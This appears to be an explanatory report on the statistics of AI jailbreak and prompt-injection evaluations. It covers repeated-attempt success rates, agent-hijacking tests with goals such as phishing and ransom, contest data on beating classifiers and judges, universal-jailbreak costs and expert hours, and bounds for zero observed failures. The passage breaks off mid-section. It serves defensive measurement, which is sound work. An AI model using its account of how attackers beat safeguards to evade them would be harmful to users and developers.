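These figures date from July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says the model performs similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November, so Opus 5 is no longer a guide to the newest Claude models.

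### Repeating one attack 25 times

An attacker doesn't need a new idea for every attempt, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* measured this with an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a simulated workplace with email and files. The attacks tried to make the agent do one of five things:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
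- download and run a malicious program
- send a stranger a login code
- send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day
- steal and delete the user's largest files, then send a ransom demand

On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average rose to 80%.

On average, about a fifth of attacks still failed after 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically all of them would have worked by then, so chance does not explain a large part of the original 43% failure rate. Success rates also differed widely between tasks, and CAISI recommends reporting each task's rate separately because a ransom demand does far more damage than a harmless email.

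Better attacks raised the success rate more than repeated attempts did. In a separate comparison, CAISI and the AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model and raised the success rate from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. A test that only repeats old attacks can therefore give a low ASR at K even when K is large.

### How long attackers took to succeed

Evaluators can count how many attempts each attacker needs instead of fixing K. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) did this in a public contest with 839 participants and cash prizes. Each team wrote an email meant to trick a simulated assistant into sending a message. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence missed it, and the assistant sent exactly the right message.

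Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 submissions in the main phase achieved all this. Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated a team success rate, the share of teams that eventually solved a challenge, out of those that attempted it. On the task that also involved stealing a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model acting as judge, and 17% beat all the defences together. Most of the gap between the submission and team rates comes from retries. The two rates also cover different sets of challenges, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason.

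For the teams that succeeded, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted the submissions before the first success.

| Defence | Average submissions before success | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 |
| TaskTracker, which monitors the model's internal state | 159 | 519 |
| Language model judge | 506 | 948 |

On this measure, attackers needed nearly six times as many attempts to beat the judge as to beat the classifier. But few teams were close to the average. If every team had the same fixed chance of success on each submission, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean. The spreads, which look like standard deviations, are about two to five times the mean. Some teams must have succeeded quickly, perhaps with a method that had worked on an earlier challenge, while others needed thousands of submissions.

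The averages also leave out every team that gave up. Suppose five teams succeed after 100 attempts each and five quit after 1,000 each. The average among the successful teams is 100, but the ten teams made 5,500 attempts for five successes, or one success per 1,100 attempts. Medical researchers handle the same problem, patients who leave a trial early, with survival analysis, which uses each patient's data up to the point of leaving. A red team could use it to plot the share of attackers who had succeeded after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

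An ASR per submission has a different bias. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that it partly reflects where teams spent their effort, since a team may fail hundreds of times on one challenge and then reuse the solution on others. The team success rate counts each team once per challenge, but it still depends on how long teams were willing to try.

### From a curve to a monthly forecast

To forecast how many attackers will succeed, one needs a curve of ASR at K and an estimate of how many attempts each attacker will make. Suppose a service faces 500 attackers a month, each with one goal, and its safeguard has the curve that Gray Swan measured for Opus 4.5.

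| Attackers | Attempts each | ASR at K | Successful attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 4.7% | 14 |
| 150 | 10 | 33.6% | 50 |
| 50 | 100 | 63.0% | 32 |
| 500 in total | | | 96 |

Applying the single-attempt rate to all 500 attackers would give 24 successes, a quarter of this figure. The formula for independent attempts would give 121. The 50 most persistent attackers, a tenth of the total, achieve a third of the successes, and the forecast depends heavily on how many attackers are that persistent. An operator can estimate persistence from its logs if it can link each attacker's accounts.

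### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular service handles billions a day. A test may therefore produce no failures even when the service will have many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast such failures from the test prompts that came closest to causing one.

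The first step is to estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour when the model answers it once. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1%, but a test with one response per prompt would probably record it as safe. Testers can estimate this probability by collecting many responses to each prompt. For one exact response, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which takes far less computation and works even when the probability is extremely small.

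Most of the danger comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, the extreme quantiles of the distribution. Q(n) is the probability cutoff that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest probability is a rough estimate of Q(1,000). A service that receives 100,000 such prompts should expect the most dangerous one to have a probability near Q(100,000), which the test is too small to measure.

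To estimate it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, and converting any score back gives a probability between 0 and 1. According to extreme value theory, the highest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three general shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a nearly straight line:

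ln(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. For a service with n prompts, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

score at n = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast of Q(n). Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in n multiplies ln Q(n) by the same factor, which is two-thirds in this invented example.

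| Rarity of the prompt | Elicitation probability | As a power of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | −6 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | −4 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | −2.67 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.78 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | −1.19 | Forecast |

The test would almost certainly show no failures, because even its worst prompt produces a harmful answer only once in 10,000 responses. But with 100,000 prompts, the worst one would have a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer.

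The chance that at least one of the n prompts does so is the aggregate risk. It uses the same reasoning as the formula for K attempts, but gives each prompt its own probability:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In the example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts is a little over 10%, several times the risk from the worst prompt alone, because many moderately dangerous prompts add to it.

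#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then compared the forecast with the actual value.

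The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives a higher figure of 86%, which applies to forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of 50 is large, but many of the probabilities were so small that a large relative error would make no practical difference. The Gumbel method also underestimated the risk less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72% for the simpler method. This is an important advantage because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

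Most of these tests predicted the probability of one exact sentence, which is convenient but unrealistic because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues collected full responses and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 0.5. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but not to certify that a risk is below some small limit.

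#### What the forecast assumes about attackers

The greatest limitation of these experiments is that the attackers don't adapt. The prompts for each substance came from one set of instructions, and nobody revised them after reading the model's answers. A real attacker who got a harmful answer from the prompt that had a 1.7% chance of producing one could send it another 200 times, with a 97% chance of getting at least one more. The aggregate risk accounts for only one response per prompt.

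The method also assumes the test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. If a new jailbreak appears after release, results from the old prompts don't measure how well it works. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but a trial can't include techniques that attackers haven't invented yet. They also propose recalculating the forecast from live traffic, which would pick up changes in the prompts as they happened.

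The forecasts also rest on only ten scores, so a different random sample of test prompts could change them considerably. A small test may also contain no prompts from the part of the tail where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of test prompts. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line a million-fold, and there is no evidence that it stays straight that far.

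### Estimating how often one prompt fails

Newer methods reduce the number of responses needed to estimate the rate of a rare failure on a single prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, testers need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one. They can avoid much of that sampling if they have a less safe version of the same model, in which the failure is common.

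One approach is importance sampling. Testers collect responses from a less safe model and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the less safe model. A response that is 1,000 times less likely from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, report that this method reduced the number of responses needed by a factor of 10 to 20 in a 2026 study by Angell and colleagues.

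Pernice and Aranguri's own method, also from 2026, mixes the two models' predictions for the next word at each step of a response. The proportion α ranges from 0, which is the unsafe model, to 1, which is the original. They found that once the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Testers can therefore measure the rate at values of α where failures are common and extend the line to α = 1. For example, if the mixed model failed on a prompt 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the line would give 0.1% at α = 0.8 and 0.01%, or one in 10,000, for the original model.

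The blended method was tested on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, using harmful prompts that had produced no failures in 100 responses. The task was to predict which prompts would produce at least one failure in 100,000 responses. The blended method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses.

That result shows the method is good at separating prompts that sometimes fail from those that practically never do. It is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate, and it comes from one small model. Pernice and Aranguri also caution that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere. Outside evaluators could rarely use the method on a commercial model, since they would need a less safe version of it and access to both models' internal predictions.

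Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows, while Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model will fail on a given prompt. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their method could also work for a whole automated red team, by measuring how often it breaks each blended model and extrapolating to the original model. The forecast would then account for adaptive attackers, but they haven't tested this.

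## Stating how strong the test attackers were

A block rate is an average over crude and skilled attempts, so the same safeguard can have very different rates depending on who attacks it.

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.9% of crude attempts and 40% of skilled ones. If 95% of attempts are crude and 5% are skilled, then

block rate = 0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 40% = 96.9%

With equal numbers of each,

block rate = 0.5 × 99.9% + 0.5 × 40% = 70.0%

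A large number of crude attacks therefore raises the block rate. The table shows a hypothetical service that receives 1,000 skilled attempts a month and a varying number of crude ones.

| Crude attempts | Crude successes | Skilled successes | All successes | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 600 | 601 | 70.0% |
| 19,000 | 19 | 600 | 619 | 96.9% |
| 190,000 | 190 | 600 | 790 | 99.6% |

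The block rate rises from 96.9% to 99.6% between the second and third rows, but the number of successful attempts grows by more than a quarter. An operator who watched only the block rate would think things had improved.

Averages can also make a worse safeguard look better. Suppose a second safeguard blocks 99% of crude attempts and 30% of skilled ones, which is worse than the first safeguard against both kinds. In a test where 99% of attempts are crude, it would still score 98.3% overall, higher than the first safeguard's 96.9%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Averages can hide real improvements too. If the first safeguard's block rate against skilled attempts rose from 40% to 60%, successful attempts would fall by about a third, from 619 to 419, but the overall block rate would rise by only one point, to 97.9%.

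Medical researchers call a similar problem the spectrum effect. A scan finds large, advanced tumours more easily than small, early ones. If researchers measure the scan's detection rate on hospital patients with advanced cancer, the rate will be higher than it would be in a screening programme, where most tumours are small. One remedy is to report the detection rate separately for each stage of cancer.

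Evaluators of safeguards can do the same for each level of attacker. Readers can then weight the rates by the mix of attacks they expect. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a related breakdown, by category of biological risk. However, weighting can't make up for a test that included no skilled attackers.

### Six ways to describe an attacker

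An evaluator who reports a separate rate for skilled attempts has to say what "skilled" means. There are at least six common ways to describe an attacker's strength, and each leaves something out.

| Description | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or adaptive | Prompts written in advance, or revised after each answer | How long the attacker kept revising |
| Expertise | Novice or professional red-teamer | Tools and published methods that let a novice copy an expert |
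| Hours | 1,000 hours of testing | How many people shared the hours, and what they did |
| Queries | 200,000 prompts | How much the prompts differed from one another |
| Money | $500 to find a jailbreak | Skills and tools the attacker already had |
| Access | Chat account, programming interface or the model's own files | What the attacker was able to do with it |

These descriptions can't be converted into one another. A specialist might find a jailbreak in seven hours with 200 queries, while a script might need ten minutes and 50,000 queries to find the same one. A report is more informative if it combines several of them, as in "two specialists spent 40 hours each, revised their prompts freely and used ordinary accounts that were never banned".

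Whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive is probably the most important thing to state. When CAISI and the AI Security Institute developed new attacks for one agent, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%. More generally, a detection rate measured on non-evasive behaviour may not hold for behaviour intended to evade detection.

### Random and expert-chosen attacks on the same models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested four leading models in July 2026 with both weaker and stronger attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Each attack combined techniques from a set of 67, most adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations largely at random. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same set, favouring techniques that tend to work.

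The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one domain. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried every combination on eight requests per domain and dropped those that failed on more than half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations |
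|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's choices raised the share of universal jailbreaks twelvefold for Grok and about 26-fold for Gemini, with the same models, techniques and requests. Across both sets, 448 of 1,500 combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, or 30%. FAR.AI tested two random combinations for every expert-chosen one. With equal numbers of each, the share would have been 42%.

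The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random attacks had already exposed. Ranking the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain by attack success rate gives nearly the same order for random and expert-chosen attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). Random attacks were therefore a good guide to which domains were weakest, but they greatly understated how often an expert's attacks would succeed there.

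#### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI also expressed attacker strength in dollars. Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it estimated a minimum cost, which its press release, *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026), puts at more than $14,200.

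These prices are low for Grok and Gemini because the searches were short. About one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok, and about one in 56 for Gemini. An attacker who already had the expert's list would usually succeed on Grok within a try or two, so the price would be far below $58. But the $58 doesn't include building software like FAR.AI's, which an attacker without it would have to do first. Timm and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare models, not to estimate what a real attacker would pay.

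The price also depends on what the attacker wants. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone and claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support the $58 claim, because a jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count, and those found by random search tended to work in just one.

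#### Jailbreaks the judge may have missed

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand and found that the automated judge had missed 23.6% of the successes and recorded 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the judge made errors at those rates throughout, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal.

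The problem is worse in biology, where the judge missed about a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly across jailbreaks, even a perfect jailbreak would score around 67% and fail to qualify as universal. The misses must have been somewhat uneven, because Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. But they found none for Grok 4.5, and some of that apparent improvement could come from the judge's mistakes.

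Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's misses don't affect the comparison between models. The argument is reasonable for the large gap between the two pairs of models, since the judge would have had to miss hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Claude and GPT to close it. It is less convincing for small differences between domains or between versions of one model.

#### What the fixed attacks leave open

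All 1,500 combinations were fixed. Some included a second message, but its wording did not depend on the model's answer. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them on so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies to an attacker who has a large stock of known techniques but does not adapt them in response to refusals.

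A fixed set of attacks also becomes weaker over time, because developers block prompts that circulate widely. For this reason, Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques instead of copying the prompts. An evaluator who reused a public collection of jailbreaks for several years could report a rising block rate even if the safeguard's resistance to new attacks had not changed.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

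The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own specialists need to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The time they took is therefore more informative than whether they succeeded.

The best-known comparison is between two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI describes the difference as a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort.

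The increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain if each time comes from a single search, as it appears to. If an expert has a constant chance of finding a jailbreak in any given minute, then even with two equally strong safeguards, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first about 2.4% of the time. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600. Repeating each search with several experts who hadn't seen one another's work would narrow that interval considerably.

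The 10 minutes also partly measures how quickly an expert can look up a known method. The same system would presumably have taken longer to break before the method was published. Expert time can fall sharply when a new technique becomes public, even if the safeguard has not changed, so a measured time applies only to the date of the test.

The time needed to break safeguards also varies with the subject and the type of access. AISI found that the same model took much longer to break for biological misuse than for other harmful requests, and that two recent models from different companies took very different amounts of time to break in biology. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were quick to break because attackers can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any added filters. Reporting "seven hours" for a company's safeguards in general would mislead readers if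 the figure applied only to biology questions sent to a hosted model.

A more capable model does not necessarily have better safeguards. AISI used results from a public attack contest to compare models' scores on difficult science questions with how often attacks on those models succeeded. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing them.

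AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. This is plausible if the novice starts from nothing, but a novice who obtains the finished jailbreak may need only a few minutes to use it.

### Two versions of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic describes the attackers in its tests of Constitutional Classifiers, its filters for Claude, by hours, queries and prize money. The 2025 version blocked over 95% of 10,000 generated prompts. In a separate test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded.

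These two facts describe different versions of the product. The 183 people attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a more lenient version and ran the generated prompts against it. The claim that the lenient version was about as robust as the prototype rested on automated tests, not on another two months of human attacks. When Anthropic opened a filtered version of Claude to the public in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within the week.

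#### What the demo's participants could do

The participants in that public demo had two advantages over real attackers. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated people who kept triggering the filters and updated the filters in response.

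In other ways the participants were probably weaker than the most serious attackers. The total of 3,700 hours, divided among 339 people, comes to about 11 hours each. The 183 people who attacked the prototype averaged about 16 hours. In later tests, the four universal jailbreaks for filters of this older design took an average of 27 hours each to discover. A large total can therefore come mostly from people who gave up well before others succeeded. Reporting the distribution of hours per person, or at least the longest effort, would show how much sustained work the safeguard had faced.

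#### The design of the newer version

The 2025 filters examined prompts and answers separately, and attackers learned to write prompts that looked harmless alone and produced answers that did too. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but used 50% more computing power.

They then reduced the computing power it needed in steps, ending with the version they call production-grade. In this version, a probe that reads Claude's internal state checks every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. This version needs about one-fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier.

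Cunningham and colleagues ran the new design on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic for refusal. They compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 version. However, when they rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Much of the improvement from 0.38% therefore came from something other than the new design.

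#### What the red team found

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the production-grade version. They had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an answer from a model without safeguards. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak, which in this test meant an attack that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

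| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production-grade version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on one discovery and is very uncertain. If this version were as easy to break per query as the older design, the red team would have expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that it improves on the older design is therefore suggestive. There is almost no evidence that it is more robust than the two-stage version, although it costs much less to run.

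The attackers also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with the marking criteria, removed the limit on credits and raised the top prize to $35,000. Rewards also shifted towards attacks that answered more questions. These changes probably made the red team stronger, so the newer systems' lower rates may understate their improvement. But the new questions could have been easier or harder, and the systems guarded different Claude models, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in rates comes from the filters.

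The results for the two-stage version show most clearly why attackers shouldn't be judged by volume. Participants in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't report any such jailbreaks for the production-grade version, but they don't say whether the same experts attacked it for as long.

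#### How the hours and queries were counted

The 1,736 hours and the 30 hours were measured differently. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the 1,736 hours from activity in the system's logs, grouped into five-minute periods, whereas the person who found the vulnerability reported the 30 hours. An attacker who spent a day thinking away from the computer would add little to the logged total but might count the whole day in a personal estimate. Dividing 1,736 by 30 therefore doesn't show that the safeguard withstood 58 attacks as strong as the one that succeeded.

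The query count included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, in order to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. The cutoff is sensible, but it could also leave out a careful attacker who rarely triggered the filters.

The 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours average nearly two a minute. People can hardly devise a new attack every 30 seconds, so many were probably small variations or came from scripts. Vulnerabilities per query is therefore a poor measure on its own, because an attacker who sends ten times as many useless variations makes the safeguard look ten times as strong.

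Organisations also define success differently. FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on 75% of questions, so answering six of eight would qualify. Anthropic's "one high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak" might therefore have been "one universal jailbreak" under FAR.AI's rule, although the two organisations also use different questions and grading. AISI requires a high rate of compliance with harmful requests but doesn't give a threshold in its trends report. Evaluators should check that "universal jailbreak" means the same thing in each test before comparing the hours or dollars needed to achieve one.

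### One discovery used many times

Multiplying attack volume by the share of attempts that succeed assumes that this share stays roughly constant. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption because attempts are far more likely to succeed after its discovery. Davies notes in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, that universal jailbreaks let a user carry out harmful processes that require many exchanges with a model. One discovery can therefore lead to many successes even if the finder never shares it.

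Suppose a service faces a million attempts a month, and one in 200,000 ordinarily succeeds. The usual calculation gives five successes a month. But there is also a 10% chance each month that somebody finds and shares a universal jailbreak. People then use it successfully 50 times a day until the developer fixes the weakness 20 days later, which adds 1,000 successes.

expected successes = attempts × (1 − block rate) + chance of discovery × uses per day × days until fixed

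= 5 + 0.1 × 50 × 20 = 105

The usual calculation leaves out more than nine-tenths of the expected successes. Nine months in ten have about five successes and the tenth has about 1,005, so no month is close to the average of 105. A developer could halve the second term by fixing weaknesses in ten days instead of 20. Halving the success rate of ordinary attempts would prevent only two or three successes a month.

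The chance of discovery depends on how much effort skilled attackers put in, so the hours or money needed to find a universal jailbreak is a more useful measure here than a block rate. The other two figures depend on how attackers share methods and how quickly the developer responds, which a test of the filter doesn't measure.

#### Reuse in an online game

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how often people reuse attacks that have worked. It covers 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game, dated June 2023 to February 2024. Each player wrote instructions for a language model guarding an imaginary bank account, and tried to trick other players' models into granting access. Players could read the full text of every attack on their own account and see whether it had succeeded.

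Chen and colleagues checked whether a player who received an attack reused its text against someone else within a week. For comparison, they picked attacks circulating among similar players at the same time that this player hadn't received.

| Attack | Reused within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, succeeded | 10.0% |
| Received, failed but revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, looked like a success but scored as a failure | 1.0% |
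| Received, failed | 0.7% |
| Circulating but not received | 0.03% |

Players quickly copied successful attacks. Of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, 81% were reused within a day. Attacks that only looked successful were hardly more popular than attacks that failed outright.

This copying affected the overall success rate. Texts that attackers had received before using them made up 8.9% of attacks but 23.2% of successes. They succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. A tester who measured only new texts and applied the 4.1% rate to all 300,092 attacks in this part of the study would have forecast about 12,000 successes, but there were 18,817.

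The 10% reuse rate shouldn't go into a forecast for an AI service, because the game rewarded players for attacking one another and gave each victim a copy of the attack. On a chatbot service, the victim is usually the developer, who has no reason to reuse the attack, so methods would have to spread through forums, sales or private contacts. The models also date from 2023. However, attackers elsewhere seem likely to share the players' preference for attacks that have already worked, because a working prompt is valuable and easy to copy.

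Only six of the 3,244 players who attacked others made their first attack with a text they had received, and most reuse came from players who were already attacking. A forecast that accounts for reuse should therefore first raise the success rate of existing attackers, and add new attackers only if there is separate evidence of them.

#### After the fix

The formula above assumes that a fix ends the successes at once, but in Tensor Trust it often didn't. When attackers reused the exact text that had broken a defence, it succeeded 86% of the time before players changed the defence and 36% of the time afterwards. These percentages pool different groups of attacks, but a stricter comparison also found a partial improvement. The success rate of closely related texts fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the players whose defences had been broken than against other players.

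A professional security team can test a fix more thoroughly than players of a game can, and can look for variants before attackers try them. The team should still count successful related attacks after the fix, because blocking one wording may leave the underlying method intact. AISI notes that the developer of an open-weight model no longer hosts it and can't patch it, so a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working as long as people use that copy.

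## Reading zero failures and claims of a safety margin

A red team that makes 1,500 attempts without a success has measured an attack success rate of zero, but the true rate could be higher. If one attempt in 1,500 succeeded on average, the team would still have a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

### The rule of three

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success and no attempt affects another. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance that all n attempts fail, (1 − p)^n, has dropped to 5%:

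(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate after 1,500 failed attempts is 3 / 1,500, or 0.2%, so a million attempts of the same kind could produce up to 2,000 successes.

The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They collected published reports on appendix and gall bladder operations with no mention of a patient losing a limb or dying from a major blood vessel injury. The true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as four in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The approximation is good even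 for small samples. For 20 patients it gives an upper bound of 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

The 95% means that if evaluators calculated such bounds for many safeguards, at most about 5% of the bounds would be below the safeguard's true failure rate. Concluding that this particular safeguard has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 0.2% also requires an assumption about which rates were likely before the test. For 90% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

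### After one success or a few

The same reasoning works when some attempts succeed. If successes are rare, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = n × p. The chance of no successes is then e^(−μ), and the chance of exactly one is μ × e^(−μ). After one success, the upper bound is the μ at which the chance of seeing one or none is 5%:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05

The solution is μ = 4.74, so the upper bound on the rate is 4.74 / n. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference text for physicists, lists the limits for larger counts. The table shows the resulting upper bounds on the rate for 1,500 attempts.

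| Successes | Measured rate | Upper limit on μ | Upper bound on the rate | Successes in a million like attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 0.20% | up to 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.07% | 4.74 | 0.32% | up to 3,160 |
| 2 | 0.13% | 6.30 | 0.42% | up to 4,200 |
| 3 | 0.20% | 7.75 | 0.52% | up to 5,170 |
| 4 | 0.27% | 9.15 | 0.61% | up to 6,100 |
| 10 | 0.67% | 16.96 | 1.13% | up to 11,300 |

The difference between no successful attacks and one is smaller than it looks in a headline. If the true rate is 1 in 1,500, a safeguard tested with 1,500 attempts is about as likely to record exactly one success as none. The upper bound also gets closer to the measured rate as successes accumulate, falling from nearly five times that rate after one success to 1.7 times after ten. For Anthropic's production-grade filters, one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts is a rate of five per million,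 with an upper bound of 24 per million.

Evaluators should decide whether to report an upper bound or a two-sided interval before they see the results. An upper bound, unlike a two-sided interval, allows for error in only one direction. The Particle Data Group warns that reporting an upper bound when the count is low and a two-sided interval otherwise produces intervals that contain the true value less often than the stated 95%.

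### What weakens the bound

#### Near-duplicate attempts

Suppose the 1,500 attempts consist of 30 methods with 50 rewordings each. If all rewordings of a method succeed or fail together, the team has really made 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 10%, not 0.2%. Survey statisticians use a rough formula for cases in between:

effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of rewordings per method, and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 50, a correlation of only 0.1 makes 1,500 attempts equivalent to about 254 independent ones and raises the bound to 1.2%. Evaluators can't estimate r from a test with no successes, so they have to estimate it from attacks on a weaker safeguard.

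FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations of 67 techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The 0.2% bound therefore applies to further combinations chosen in the same way, but not to new techniques.

#### Stopping early

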